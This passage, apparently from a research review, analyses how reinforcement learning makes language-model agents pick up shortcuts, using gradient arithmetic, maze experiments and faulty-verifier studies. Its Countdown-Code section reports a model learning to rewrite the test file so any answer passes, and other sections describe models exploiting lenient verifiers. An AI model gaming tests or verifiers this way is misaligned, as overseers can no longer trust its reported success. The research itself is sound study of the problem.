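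After the first step in the toy example, the agent already searches on 90 per cent of factual questions, so h(1 − h) has fallen from 0.25 to 0.09. A second step, with the original gap of 0.30, therefore adds only 0.26 to each weight, and a third adds 0.13. The weights keep growing, but each further unit of log-odds takes nearly three times as long as the one before. The cue therefore gains most of its weight while the agent is still learning when to search.

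The gradient also fades in policies less simple than the toy one. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves this for a policy with three possible outcomes (success, a safe fallback and an error). As the probability p of any one outcome approaches 1, the size of the policy gradient is at most a constant times 1 − p. The proof assumes only a limit on how sharply the outcome probabilities change with the parameters.

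A model trained with GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every response gets the same reward. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) calculates that, with eight responses per group, this happens 43 per cent of the time at a success rate of 90 per cent, and 92 per cent of the time at a success rate of 99 per cent. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) gives the same reason why GRPO stalls on problems that a model already solves.

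Dividing by the standard deviation softens the decline a little. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives a gradient that scales with √(p(1 − p)) rather than p(1 − p), where p is now the success rate on the prompt. At a success rate of 99 per cent, this leaves 20 per cent of the maximum push instead of 4. But this calculation uses the true success rate. In sampled groups of eight, the figure is only about 6 per cent, because most groups are unanimous at that rate.

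Now suppose the toy agent had made the right choice almost every time before training, searching on 99 per cent of factual questions and 1 per cent of mathematics problems. The same step would add 0.03 to the cue weight, and the cue would then raise searches on mathematics by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An agent that is already this competent should gain very little from the cue.

The formula suggests that if "competence" helps a shortcut form, it does so while the agent is getting better at choosing when to call the tool. Being highly skilled at this from the outset protects against the shortcut.

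### Useless calls that cost nothing

After the first step, the toy agent searches on 68 per cent of the mathematics problems it trains on. Later steps won't lower that rate, because the agent earns the same reward on these problems whether or not it searches (a reward gap of 0). The agent that Yang and colleagues trained also had no penalty to pull it back if it drifted from the base model.

Adding the cue to some of the mathematics problems would not help the toy agent either. Those prompts would break the correlation, but an agent that searched on them would lose nothing. This is a real difference from the bird photographs, where a network that relies on the background gets the waterbirds on land wrong and pays for every mistake. For a tool-using agent, a counterexample is only a correction if the useless call lowers the reward. (In practice a pointless search may distract the agent and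 cost it some correct answers, and the runs with a weaker correlation suggest that real agents are easier to correct than the toy.)

Yang and colleagues tested a remedy that subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each tool call a second language model judged unnecessary. Agents trained this way showed cue effects of at most 0.3 points on mathematics problems.

The toy model does not predict such a success. If unnecessary searches on mathematics problems incur a penalty of 0.5, the constant falls to −0.50 in the first step, while the cue and task weights still rise to 0.75. The agent then searches on 38 per cent of mathematics problems without the cue and 56 per cent with it, so the cue effect has grown to 18 points. The penalty makes searching rarer, but it does not affect the cue weight because no mathematics problem in training has the cue.

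Perhaps the penalty worked in the real experiment because it also applied to the factual questions. The judge was told to call a search necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without it, and a strict judge could reject many searches for well-known facts. In the toy, rejecting more than 60 per cent of these searches would turn the gap of 0.30 negative, and the cue would lose weight. The agent might then have almost stopped searching. Yang and colleagues report the effects of this reward only on mathematics problems, so this can't be ruled out. Alternatively, a real network may have learned from a few penalties that mathematics never requires a search, and this may have overridden the cue.

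### Cues that are easy to read

Williams's rule multiplies the push by the value of the input, so a feature with a larger value gains weight faster. Suppose the cue enters the toy model with the value 2 instead of 1. Its weight rises to 1.5 in the first step. Multiplying that weight by the input of 2 adds 3.0 to the log-odds, four times the 0.75 that the cue added when its value was 1. The agent would then search on 98 per cent of mathematics problems with the cue.

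*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) describes the same effect for networks trained on labelled examples. Each feature has an eigenvalue λ, which measures how prominent it is in the training data given the way the network processes its inputs. The error along that feature shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. If one feature's eigenvalue is four times another's, the network has removed 94 per cent of the error along the first by the time it has removed half the error along the second.

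A model that learns a feature faster does not necessarily keep relying on it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial data with two features and scaled one of them up to make it easier to extract. When the scaled feature was 64 times as large, a nonlinear network relied on it too heavily, even though it predicted the label 85 per cent of the time and the other feature did so 90 per cent of the time. Linear models showed little of this bias, presumably because the many examples in which the two features disagreed let them correct their early preference. The toy model is also linear in its log-odds, but its training prompts never separate the cue from the task, so training does not correct an early preference.

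Lim and colleagues did find a lasting effect in linear networks, but it had a different cause. They varied how much of the data a feature dominated. The dominant feature kept more influence even after training converged, as long as the examples within each cluster differed enough from one another.

A language model can probably detect a fixed string in a fixed place more easily than it can detect that a question asks for a fact, since such questions can take countless forms. If so, the WEB_INDEX line would have had an advantage as a cue from the start. Nobody has measured how strongly the agent represents the line internally.

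### What the toy leaves out

In the toy model, the cue adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever else is in the prompt. Real features interact, and there are signs of this in the WEB_INDEX run. On DeepMath problems without the line, the search rate rose from 0.4 per cent in the base model to 2.7 per cent after training, and adding the line raised it to 22.6 per cent. In log-odds, training added 1.9 without the line and the line added a further 2.4, roughly the equal shares of the toy model. On GSM8K, however, the line added 4.3, so no single cue weight fits both sets of problems. These figures are rough because the lowest rates come from only a handful of searches.

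The toy model's inputs are fixed, but a language model computes its features from the text, and training changes that computation. As a cue becomes useful, the network can get better at detecting it, which would make an already easy cue even easier to detect. How an update on one prompt affects the model's behavior on another then depends on how much the two prompts' gradients overlap, rather than on a short list of shared features.

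The reward gap also changes during training, because the agent learns to write different queries and read the results differently. A tool that was barely worth calling at first may therefore become valuable. Bottman and Oblomkov leave this effect out of their single-step formula and treat the changing success rate separately.

The optimizer also matters. Language-model training commonly uses Adam, which scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients and carries part of earlier updates forward (momentum). The scaling would reduce the advantage of a large input. In an idealized first step, a cue with the value 2 would have twice the influence of a cue with the value 1, instead of four times. Momentum delays any reversal. When Bottman and Oblomkov compared their formula with actual runs, the model's behaviour kept moving in the old direction for some time after the push had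 changed sign. Even with momentum included, the formula predicted the reversal 4 to 8 steps too early.

Finally, a reward gap of 0 means no push on average, but individual groups can still push either way by chance. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied an extreme case in which a coin toss decided every reward. The expected advantage was zero, yet training still made the models' outputs more predictable because of clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. Training without any useful reward could therefore, in principle, strengthen an association that the model already had. This effect probably played little part in the tool experiment, because each batch of 64 prompts seems to have been used for only one update. Clipping compares the current policy with the one that produced the responses, and the two are the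 same before the first update.

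## How uneven the data must be, and which cues are picked up

In the main runs of the tool experiment, the cue appeared on every factual question and no mathematics problem. Naturally occurring data are rarely this uneven, so it matters how quickly a shortcut weakens once some examples contradict it. Yang and colleagues tested this by training agents with the answer tag at six correlation strengths. Correlation strength is the share of tagged training prompts that belonged to the search task. At 100 per cent, no mathematics problem carried the tag, and at 50 per cent, the tagged prompts were split evenly between the two tasks.

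| Correlation strength | Cue effect on DeepMath (points) | Cue effect on GSM8K (points) | Accuracy lost on GSM8K when the tag is present (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 | 11.8 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 | −0.4 |

### A threshold or a slope

The cue effect disappears on both sets of problems between 80 and 70 per cent. The small effects in the bottom rows are about the size of those in the agent trained without any cue (1.5 and 1.8 points). Yang and colleagues suggest that training does not amplify the correlation below a certain threshold, but leave open whether that threshold would hold for other cues or for longer training.

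The runs show that correlation strength matters. If it made no difference, the three largest effects would fall at the three strongest correlations by chance only one time in 20. The case for a threshold is weaker. Each level had only one training run, and both sets of problems test that same agent, so their results are not independent evidence. On DeepMath, the effect also drops nearly as far between 100 and 90 per cent (9.6 points) as between 80 and 70 (11.7 points). If the one agent trained at 70 per cent had shown a cue effect of 6 points, the column would look like a gradual decline.

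The choice of scale may also exaggerate the step. Training acts on log-odds, and a given change in log-odds produces far fewer extra searches when the agent rarely searches to begin with. In log-odds, the DeepMath effects are 2.9, 2.5, 2.1, 0.0, 2.7 and 1.0, from the strongest correlation to the weakest. The 2.7 at 60 per cent is unreliable, because that agent searched on only 0.1 per cent of problems without the tag. Still, only the 70 per cent run, at 0.0, stands out on this scale.

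A simple additive model predicts a gradual decline. If half of all prompts carry the cue at every level, the cue effect in the toy model after one training step falls from 14 points at 100 per cent to 10 at 70 and 8 at 50. It never reaches zero, because the toy agent loses no reward for a useless search. Adding a penalty could produce a point where the cue stops gaining weight. For an agent that is equally undecided on both tasks, however, that point would be at 75 per cent only if a useless search lost three times as much reward as a useful one gained.

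Following the tag probably did hurt the real agent's performance. At full correlation, the tag lowered its accuracy on GSM8K by 11.8 points but raised its search rate by only 9.5 points. Even if every extra search had spoiled a correct answer, that would explain only 9.5 points of the loss, so the tag must have affected the answers in another way too. When a tenth of the tagged prompts were mathematics problems, the loss fell to 5.0 points. Tagged mathematics problems therefore seem to have corrected the agent in a way that the toy model doesn't capture.

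Other studies of this kind in language models mostly compare two levels of correlation, which is not enough to locate a threshold. Li and colleagues used cues that matched image quality about 90 per cent of the time or not at all. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared spurious correlations of 10 and 90 per cent in mathematical reasoning, instruction-following and questions about documents. The models often, but not always, did worse at 90 per cent, and no training method was the most robust on every task. The methods were supervised fine-tuning and two ways of learning from a fixed set of judged responses, so none of these models learned from its own fresh attempts, as an agent trained with GRPO does.

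### Mazes with rare counterexamples

Experiments with small agents in simulated mazes cover a much wider range of settings, with several seeds for each. They concern goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. The unintended goal is a proxy that led to the same behaviour as the intended goal in most of training.

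In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three environments in which a mouse moves through a maze. In the first, the mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse that always heads for the corner does just as well as one that seeks the cheese, except in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. These mazes are called distinguishing levels, because the true goal (reaching the cheese) and the proxy (reaching the corner) require different behaviour. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison, and then tested every agent on distinguishing levels.

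The standard training method, domain randomization, draws new levels at random from this mixture. The table gives the share at which agents trained that way began to follow the true goal reliably.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed | Return on ordinary levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the corner | about 10% | high at every share |
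| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% | high at every share |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% | high, except when every level was distinguishing |

The last column shows final performance, as a check on competence. Agents in the first two environments did well on the ordinary task whatever the data mix, and so did those in Keys and Chests as long as training included some ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels, agents with low true reward scored well on the proxy, so incompetence alone does not explain their low reward. Which goal these competent agents followed depended on the data mix.

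Competence alone does not explain this finding, because agents that were about equally good at the ordinary task ended up with or without a shortcut depending on the share of counterexamples. An agent may still need some competence before a shortcut can form, since none of these experiments kept an agent incompetent and checked whether it formed one. The shortcut also contributes to measured competence, because a mouse that runs to the corner collects the cheese on ordinary levels.

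Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods in which an adversary chooses the levels. It favours those with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible return and the agent's current return. A mouse that heads for the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of these methods produced agents that followed the true goal when only 1 per cent of the underlying levels were distinguishing. The strongest version, which could also edit levels and had access to the exact best return, did so in all three environments at every share of distinguishing levels above zero.

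These methods start from the same mixture of levels as domain randomization but change which ones the agent practises on, so their success is further evidence that the data mix matters. A failure in Keys and Chests is consistent with this. The best return there is hard to estimate from experience, and an adversary that relied on such estimates failed to pick out the distinguishing levels. Its agents did worse than those trained on random levels.

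### Why a rare counterexample may not be enough

A short theorem from the same study shows why standard training can produce an agent that pursues a proxy. With all returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Its average return is therefore within α of the maximum, where α is the share of distinguishing levels. If training stops somewhere within ε of the maximum and α ≤ ε, the proxy agent is a possible end point. The theorem does not show that training will end there. That depends on which rule the agent finds first and how easily it can find the other.

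The percentages from the mazes and the tool experiment are hard to compare, partly because a tagged mathematics problem counts as a distinguishing level only if a pointless search on it lowers the reward. The amounts of data also differ greatly. A maze agent trained with domain randomization for 200 million steps saw about 1.6 million levels. When 1 per cent of those levels were distinguishing, it saw about 16,000 counterexamples but still learned the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner. The language model trained on 1,920 prompts. If half of them carried the tag, it saw fewer than 200 tagged mathematics problems at a correlation strength of 80 per cent.

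*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) offers a way to think about share and number together. It treats supervised learning as compression, where the total length for a rule is the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus the number needed to describe the data using it. A simple shortcut takes few bits to describe, but each exception adds bits to the description of the data. The true rule may take many bits to describe, but those bits are counted only once.

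As an invented example, suppose the true rule makes no mistakes but takes 500 bits more to describe than the shortcut. If the shortcut is wrong on 10 per cent of examples, correcting it takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the true rule gives the shorter total description after about 1,070 examples. If the shortcut is wrong on 1 per cent, the switch comes after about 6,200 examples, and if it is never wrong, there is no switch. In experiments on a partly synthetic benchmark, Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks moved from one feature to another in the order this theory predicts. Under the theory, more data can also lead a network to adopt an unreliable feature, if that feature is the more complex one.

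Longer training in the mazes partly supported the idea that the number of distinguishing levels matters. In Cheese on a Dish, agents with 0.1 per cent distinguishing levels gradually stopped pursuing the dish when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, agents trained for even 1.5 billion steps did worse than most of the adversarial methods did in 200 million. The compression theory is about labelled data, so it doesn't directly apply to rewards, but *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports a related pattern in agents. In a simple grid world, they learned in stages, and the trade-off between performance and simplicity shifted during training.

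### Cues that are easier to read than the task

Cheese on a Dish also shows how much the threshold depends on the cue. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking one kind of object's position. The main experiments used one grid for the cheese and six identical grids for the dish, to encourage agents to follow the dish. With a single grid for each object, agents trained by domain randomization were fairly resistant to the proxy even when distinguishing levels were very rare. The extra dish grids made them much more susceptible, although the dish predicted the cheese's position no better than before.

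An earlier experiment measured how easy each feature was to read and also varied the counterexamples. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, trained the small language model GPT-2 to continue film reviews. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from which GRPO descends. Each prompt contained a target feature, a cue, both or neither. The model earned reward for a positive continuation if the target feature was present and a negative one if it was absent. In one task, the target feature was a high rating out of ten at the start of the review, and the cue was the word "review" after the rating.

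Extractability, how easily the model can detect a feature, was measured by description length. A small classifier learns to recognize the feature from the model's internal representations, and the description length is the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels with the classifier's help. If the classifier becomes accurate after few examples, the description length is low and the feature is easy to extract. Evidence against the cue is the share p of all training prompts that contain the cue without the target feature. The remaining prompts were split evenly between those with both features and those with neither, so the target feature never appeared without the cue in training.

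For these proportions, the correlation strength defined above is (1 − p)/(1 + p). The table lists five of the tasks, ordered by how hard the target feature is relative to its cue, hardest first. For each task, it gives the evidence the model needed to earn high reward on prompts containing only the cue.

| Target feature | Cue | Bits for the target | Bits for the cue | Evidence needed | Correlation strength at that point |
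| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| even number of spaces near the start | opening hyphen | 907 | 171 | 50% | 33% |
| high rating | the word "review" | 207 | 117 | 5% | 90% |
| "film" rather than "movie" | opening "A" | 174 | 113 | 1% | 98% |
| dollar sign | hash sign | 107 | 169 | none | 100% |
| opening hyphen | even number of spaces near the start | 159 | 897 | none | 100% |

The harder the target feature was to extract, the more counterexamples the model needed. These results are evidence against any general threshold near 75 per cent. One per cent of counterexamples was enough for the choice between "film" and "movie", but even 20 per cent, which corresponds to a correlation strength of 67 per cent, was not enough for the number of spaces. The first and last rows use the same two features with their roles swapped. An opening hyphen was an easy rule to learn when it was the target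 and also a powerful cue when it was irrelevant.

However, although the model at the 50 per cent level did well on prompts with only the cue, its reward dropped sharply on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues think it had learned to write a negative continuation every time, as if the target feature were never present, and so had stopped using the shortcut without learning the task. In most of the other tasks, too, more evidence against the cue did not reliably help when the target feature appeared alone, a combination absent from training.

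This study can't show whether a model must be competent to pick up a shortcut, because the researchers discarded runs that failed a minimum test of competence, earning high reward on prompts with neither feature. They found similar patterns in GPT-2 Large, in a second task about toxic text and in a small transformer trained from scratch on sequences of digits. All of these models are tiny by current standards. Li and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters, but neither group varied extractability and evidence together.

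Extractability, as Cruz and colleagues measured it, is only one measure of how easy a feature is. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) distinguishes predictivity, how well a feature correlates with the label, from availability, how easily a model can extract and use it, and notes that availability is much harder to define. Researchers have measured availability by how simple a boundary separates the classes, by how smoothly the feature varies with the input, and by how well a linear classifier can read it before training. These measures can disagree. The WEB_INDEX line and a line reading CODE are both fixed strings at the start of a prompt, so a classifier could presumably detect either almost perfectly. Yet when each marked the factual questions, only the WEB_INDEX line produced a clear shortcut. Extractability measures how easily a model can detect a cue, but not how easily it learns to connect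 that cue to a search.

### What the agent learned earlier

The order in which an agent meets the features may matter as well. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents that learn a series of tasks with animals in conditioning experiments. An animal that has already learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, an effect called blocking. When the light and tone appear together from the start, the animal learns mostly about the more noticeable one, which is called overshadowing. The study's model of how agents learn values predicts both effects.

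Blocking implies that a tag introduced only after the agent has learned when to search should gain little weight. The toy model leads to the same prediction, but a simple reading of the competence hypothesis leads to the opposite. The cues in the tool experiment were present from the start, so the results do not show how a skilled agent would respond to a new cue.

### A case where imbalance helped

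In all the studies so far, reliance on the shortcut rose, or at least did not fall, when there were fewer counterexamples. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) found the reverse in a supervised task. Each example was a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the network had to classify their sum as odd or even. The shortcut was to answer according to whether the largest number was odd or even. The researchers varied the share of training examples on which the shortcut gave the right answer, then tested the networks on examples where it was always wrong.

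| Network | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two layers, two attention heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |

Each figure is the share of 30 seeds that reached perfect accuracy on the test at some point. None of the larger networks learned the true rule from balanced data, but most did when the data favoured the shortcut nine to one. The one-layer networks got stuck on the shortcut when trained on that uneven data.

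At 50 per cent, the shortcut is right only half the time, so learning it gains nothing. The larger network failed there because it did not learn the task, not because a shortcut misled it. Whether a sum is odd or even depends on every number, which makes it hard to learn gradually, and finding the largest number may have given the network a useful first step. When the researchers made the task easier by using numbers from 0 to 10, the larger network learned it in every run, even with balanced data.

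Chou and Hoang propose an explanation based on gradients. The network quickly learns the shortcut, after which the examples that agree with it produce almost no error and so almost no gradient. The minority of examples on which the shortcut fails still produce large gradients. From these, a network with enough capacity can learn the true rule alongside the shortcut and eventually replace the shortcut with it. At a 90:10 imbalance, the minority's gradient was about 17 times as large as the majority's in the larger network and about 9 times as large in the one-layer network.

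A ratio of 9 is not in itself evidence of progress, because a network that has learned only the shortcut can produce it. Such a network does best by following the shortcut with 90 per cent confidence, which leaves an error of 0.1 on each majority example and 0.9 on each minority example. Since majority examples are nine times as numerous, the gradients from the two groups cancel and the network stops changing. The one-layer networks were close to this point, with the two gradients pointing in almost exactly opposite directions. In the larger networks that learned the rule, the gradients had largely stopped opposing each other. The measurements fit the proposed mechanism, but Chou and Hoang did not test it by intervening on the gradients.

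In supervised training, minority examples have a strong influence because the network is trained towards the correct label, however low a probability it gave that label. Reinforcement learning lacks this feature. An agent learns only from the actions it tries, so its push, h(1 − h) times the reward gap, is as small when the policy is confidently wrong as when it is confidently right. The next table compares the pushes per 100 examples for a learner that follows a shortcut with 90 per cent probability and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer.

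| | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push on each of the 90 examples where the shortcut is right | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Push on each of the 10 examples where it is wrong | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Total push towards the shortcut | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| Total push away from it | 9.0 | 0.9 |

The supervised learner has stopped changing, but the agent's updates still favour the shortcut by nine to one. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, doesn't change this ratio, because the standard deviation is the same for success rates of 10 and 90 per cent. The agent could still stop relying on the shortcut if it also had a feature that separated the two kinds of example, but the counterexamples would not gain the extra weight that the supervised mechanism requires.

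Training length is another obstacle, because the networks passed through their data up to 15,000 times, whereas the tool-using agents saw theirs less than twice. The supervised result is also not always stable. With stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, 21 of the 30 larger networks learned the rule at the 90:10 imbalance, but 15 of those 21 later lost it. Imbalance helped in all four versions of the task that the researchers ran with 30 seeds, but the deeper network did not do better in all of them. In one version, where the answer was the remainder after dividing the sum by three, a one-layer network did best.

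### Variety as well as balance

A correlation can also weaken because the data are more varied, even without direct counterexamples. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm by imitation, without rewards, on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera position and instruction. When they put the camera in the first position but gave the second instruction, the arm often carried out the first instruction.

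The researchers then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both camera positions. The robot still had no demonstration of either original task from the other position, but its score for relying on the shortcut fell from 0.6 to 0, and its success rate on the unfamiliar combinations rose from 20 to 75 per cent. The robot presumably learned from the new data that the camera position did not determine the task.

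More variety in the training data does not help if each variation is correlated with a particular task. In simulation, when every task had its own camera position, increasing the number of positions from 2 to 10 reduced success on unfamiliar combinations to zero. Across the simulated experiments, Xing and colleagues also found that models stopped relying on the shortcut before they mastered the task. Reliance on a shortcut can therefore change separately from skill at the task, at least in imitation learning.

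For the tool-using agent, the equivalent of the third object would be another kind of question, such as translation, with the answer tag on half of the examples and no need for tagged mathematics problems. If the cue effect on mathematics still fell, the agent would have learned something general about the tag. Otherwise, it would probably have learned only that translation needs no search.

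## When training amplifies a shortcut and when it suppresses it

A base model already has habits when reinforcement learning begins. It calls tools on some prompts, guesses on others and repeats certain mistakes. On one account, training preserves these habits, so the trained agent has its base model's faults in roughly the same proportions. On the other, training amplifies them, and a habit found in one response in a hundred can become the most common behavior.

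Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a faulty verifier accepts wrong answers. Strictly, this is reward hacking rather than a shortcut, because the reward is at fault. But an update depends only on which responses earn reward and how likely they were, so these experiments can still show what makes a rewarded behavior more or less common.

### Wrong programs that stayed at the same level

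The best evidence for inheritance comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), in which Zhang trained small language models to write short Python programs. One set of runs rewarded programs for passing the tests that came with the task, about three on average. The other rewarded them for passing a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests. Both sets of runs used the same tasks, seeds and number of steps.

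With the weaker tests, the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set was 14.5 per cent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 per cent in the last. Some of these failures were caused by the larger set itself, but Zhang examined all 2,821 and judged the code to be wrong in 48 per cent of them. The base models already made the same mistakes before training. For 9 of the 11 recurring errors Zhang looked at, their accepted programs gave the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. After 400 steps, the two sets of runs differed by only 0.20 points in their pass rate on new tasks.

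Training had opportunities to spread the errors. In about 12 per cent of the groups in which any program passed the weaker tests, every program that passed was one that failed the larger set, so all the positive advantage went to such programs. Even so, their share did not grow, and runs of 800 steps in two other model families showed no growth either. (Only one of those families gave precise enough results to rule out a modest increase.)

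*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) bears less directly on shortcuts, though it is often cited on the same side. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on programming tasks and, with a fixed probability, inverted every test result for a whole group of responses. At rates up to 20 per cent, the average final score stayed within one point of the score from training with correct results, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. Inverting a group's results reverses all its advantages, so at a rate of 20 per cent each response's expected advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 60 per cent of its normal size and still has the correct sign. The researchers drew the errors afresh each time, so no particular wrong program earned the consistent reward that a habit needs to grow. They do not claim that their result covers persistent errors.

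### A rare habit that took over

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. The model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target. It received one file for its solution and another with the test, and it could edit both. It could therefore earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the test so that anything passed.

Khalifa and colleagues put eight models straight into reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model that had cheated in 1.2 per cent of them. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but by the end Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96 per cent of puzzles. When the cheating solutions were removed before fine-tuning, the same model's cheating stayed near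 zero throughout reinforcement learning.

Even here, the model had the habit before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned Qwen model cheated by overriding the test, whereas a smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat without demonstrations changed the target number. A base model can therefore supply a habit that training then amplifies. But demonstrations aren't always enough, since Llama3.1-8B was trained on the same ones and hardly ever cheated.

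The initial frequency matters because an agent can only learn from what it tries. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation and nothing else. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5 per cent of the time before training and 99.9 per cent afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5 to 10 per cent, and Qwen3-8B, which never produced the quotation, learned nothing. Giving partial reward for near misses raised Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50 per cent, so a low initial frequency is a barrier specifically when the reward is all-or-nothing.

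The effect of a shortcut also depends on whether it helps or hinders the real task. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers with a verifier that accepted any response containing a chosen word. Accuracy rose when the word was "Certainly", then levelled off below that of models trained with a correct verifier. It fell almost to zero when the word was "python", because the models began to write Python-like code and make up its output.

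To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a phrase t. They take the set Sₜ of responses that contain the phrase and average the advantages A* that those responses would receive from a correct verifier:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) × (sum of A* over the responses in Sₜ)

A phrase has a positive conditional advantage if responses containing it tend to be better than the model's average. When the verifier rewarded a common phrase, training collapsed if the phrase's conditional advantage was negative and plateaued if it was positive. Rare phrases spread if their conditional advantage was positive and faded if it was negative.

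That last result is odd, because a response with the rewarded phrase always earned the full reward, so the phrase should have become more likely on any single prompt. Updates that strengthened correct answers may have weakened it as a side effect, in which case whether training amplifies a habit doesn't depend only on the reward for that habit.

### The filter result

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, try to explain when each account holds. They start from an idealized case in which training neither favours nor disfavours a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

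Suppose training maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the base model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If π₀ is the base model, the best possible policy is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β)

Training multiplies the probability of each answer y to prompt x by a factor that depends only on the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Two answers with the same reward get the same factor, so their relative odds are the same as in the base model.

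Here is an invented example with β = 0.5, so that the factor for an accepted answer is e², or about 7.4:

| Answer | Base model | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 30% | 62% |
| Wrong but accepted | 10% | 21% |
| Wrong and rejected | 60% | 17% |

The accepted wrong answer is twice as common after training, which looks like amplification. But wrong answers still make up a quarter of the rewarded answers, as they did before training, which looks like inheritance. The two accounts could therefore disagree partly because researchers count different things. Li and colleagues measure the share of rewarded answers that are wrong, which they call the hack fraction. They compute it for each prompt and then average, because a share pooled over all prompts can change even when no prompt's own share does. In their experiment, pure filtering would have raised the pooled share by 0.057.

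A filter would produce the steady share seen in Zhang's runs, but the theorem doesn't explain that result because Zhang trained without a KL penalty. A filter can't explain the runs of Khalifa and colleagues, where cheating displaced correct solutions that earned the same reward.

### How one prompt changes the answer to another

Real training takes many small steps rather than jumping to the ideal policy, and this alone slightly changes the odds between two equally rewarded answers. If a model had separate parameters for every prompt, the more likely answer would become even more likely relative to the other, because the model samples it more often.

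The larger departure comes from sharing. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update made for one prompt changes its answers to others. For plain gradient steps of vanishing size, the log-probability of answer y on prompt x changes at the rate

d/dt log π(y | x) = (1/N) Σₓ′ Cov[ r(x′, y′), K((x, y), (x′, y′)) ]

The sum runs over all N training prompts x′, including x itself, and each covariance is over the answers y′ the model might give to x′. The kernel K measures how strongly two answers are coupled. It is the inner product of the gradients of their log-probabilities, and it is positive when a small gradient step that makes y′ more likely on x′ also makes y more likely on x. An answer gains probability from training on another prompt when the responses rewarded there are the ones most strongly coupled to it.

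A simplified case makes this concrete. Take one wrong answer, h, and suppose that reinforcing h on one prompt affects only h on the others, with strength κ. Let V(x′) be the pass rate, the average reward on prompt x′. That prompt then contributes

κ π(h | x′) [r(x′, h) − V(x′)]

This is the earlier single-prompt push multiplied by the coupling. If h earns a reward of 1 on the prompt, the bracket is 1 − V and h becomes more likely on every coupled prompt. If h earns 0, the bracket is −V and h becomes less likely on all of them.

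If h has the same probability p on every prompt and is accepted on a fraction u of them, its average contribution is κp(u − V). Through this channel, h grows only while u exceeds the pass rate V. If h is accepted on three quarters of prompts, it grows at a pass rate of 50 per cent and shrinks at 90 per cent, so the same mistake can grow early in training and shrink later.

Models usually make a given mistake more often on some prompts than on others, so Li and colleagues replace u with a weighted fraction. Each prompt's weight is proportional to its coupling and to how often the model makes the mistake on that prompt. A mistake that the verifier accepts on only a few prompts can still have a high weighted fraction if the model makes it mainly on those prompts. The formula does not include the number of different wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

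### Sixty-four multiplication problems

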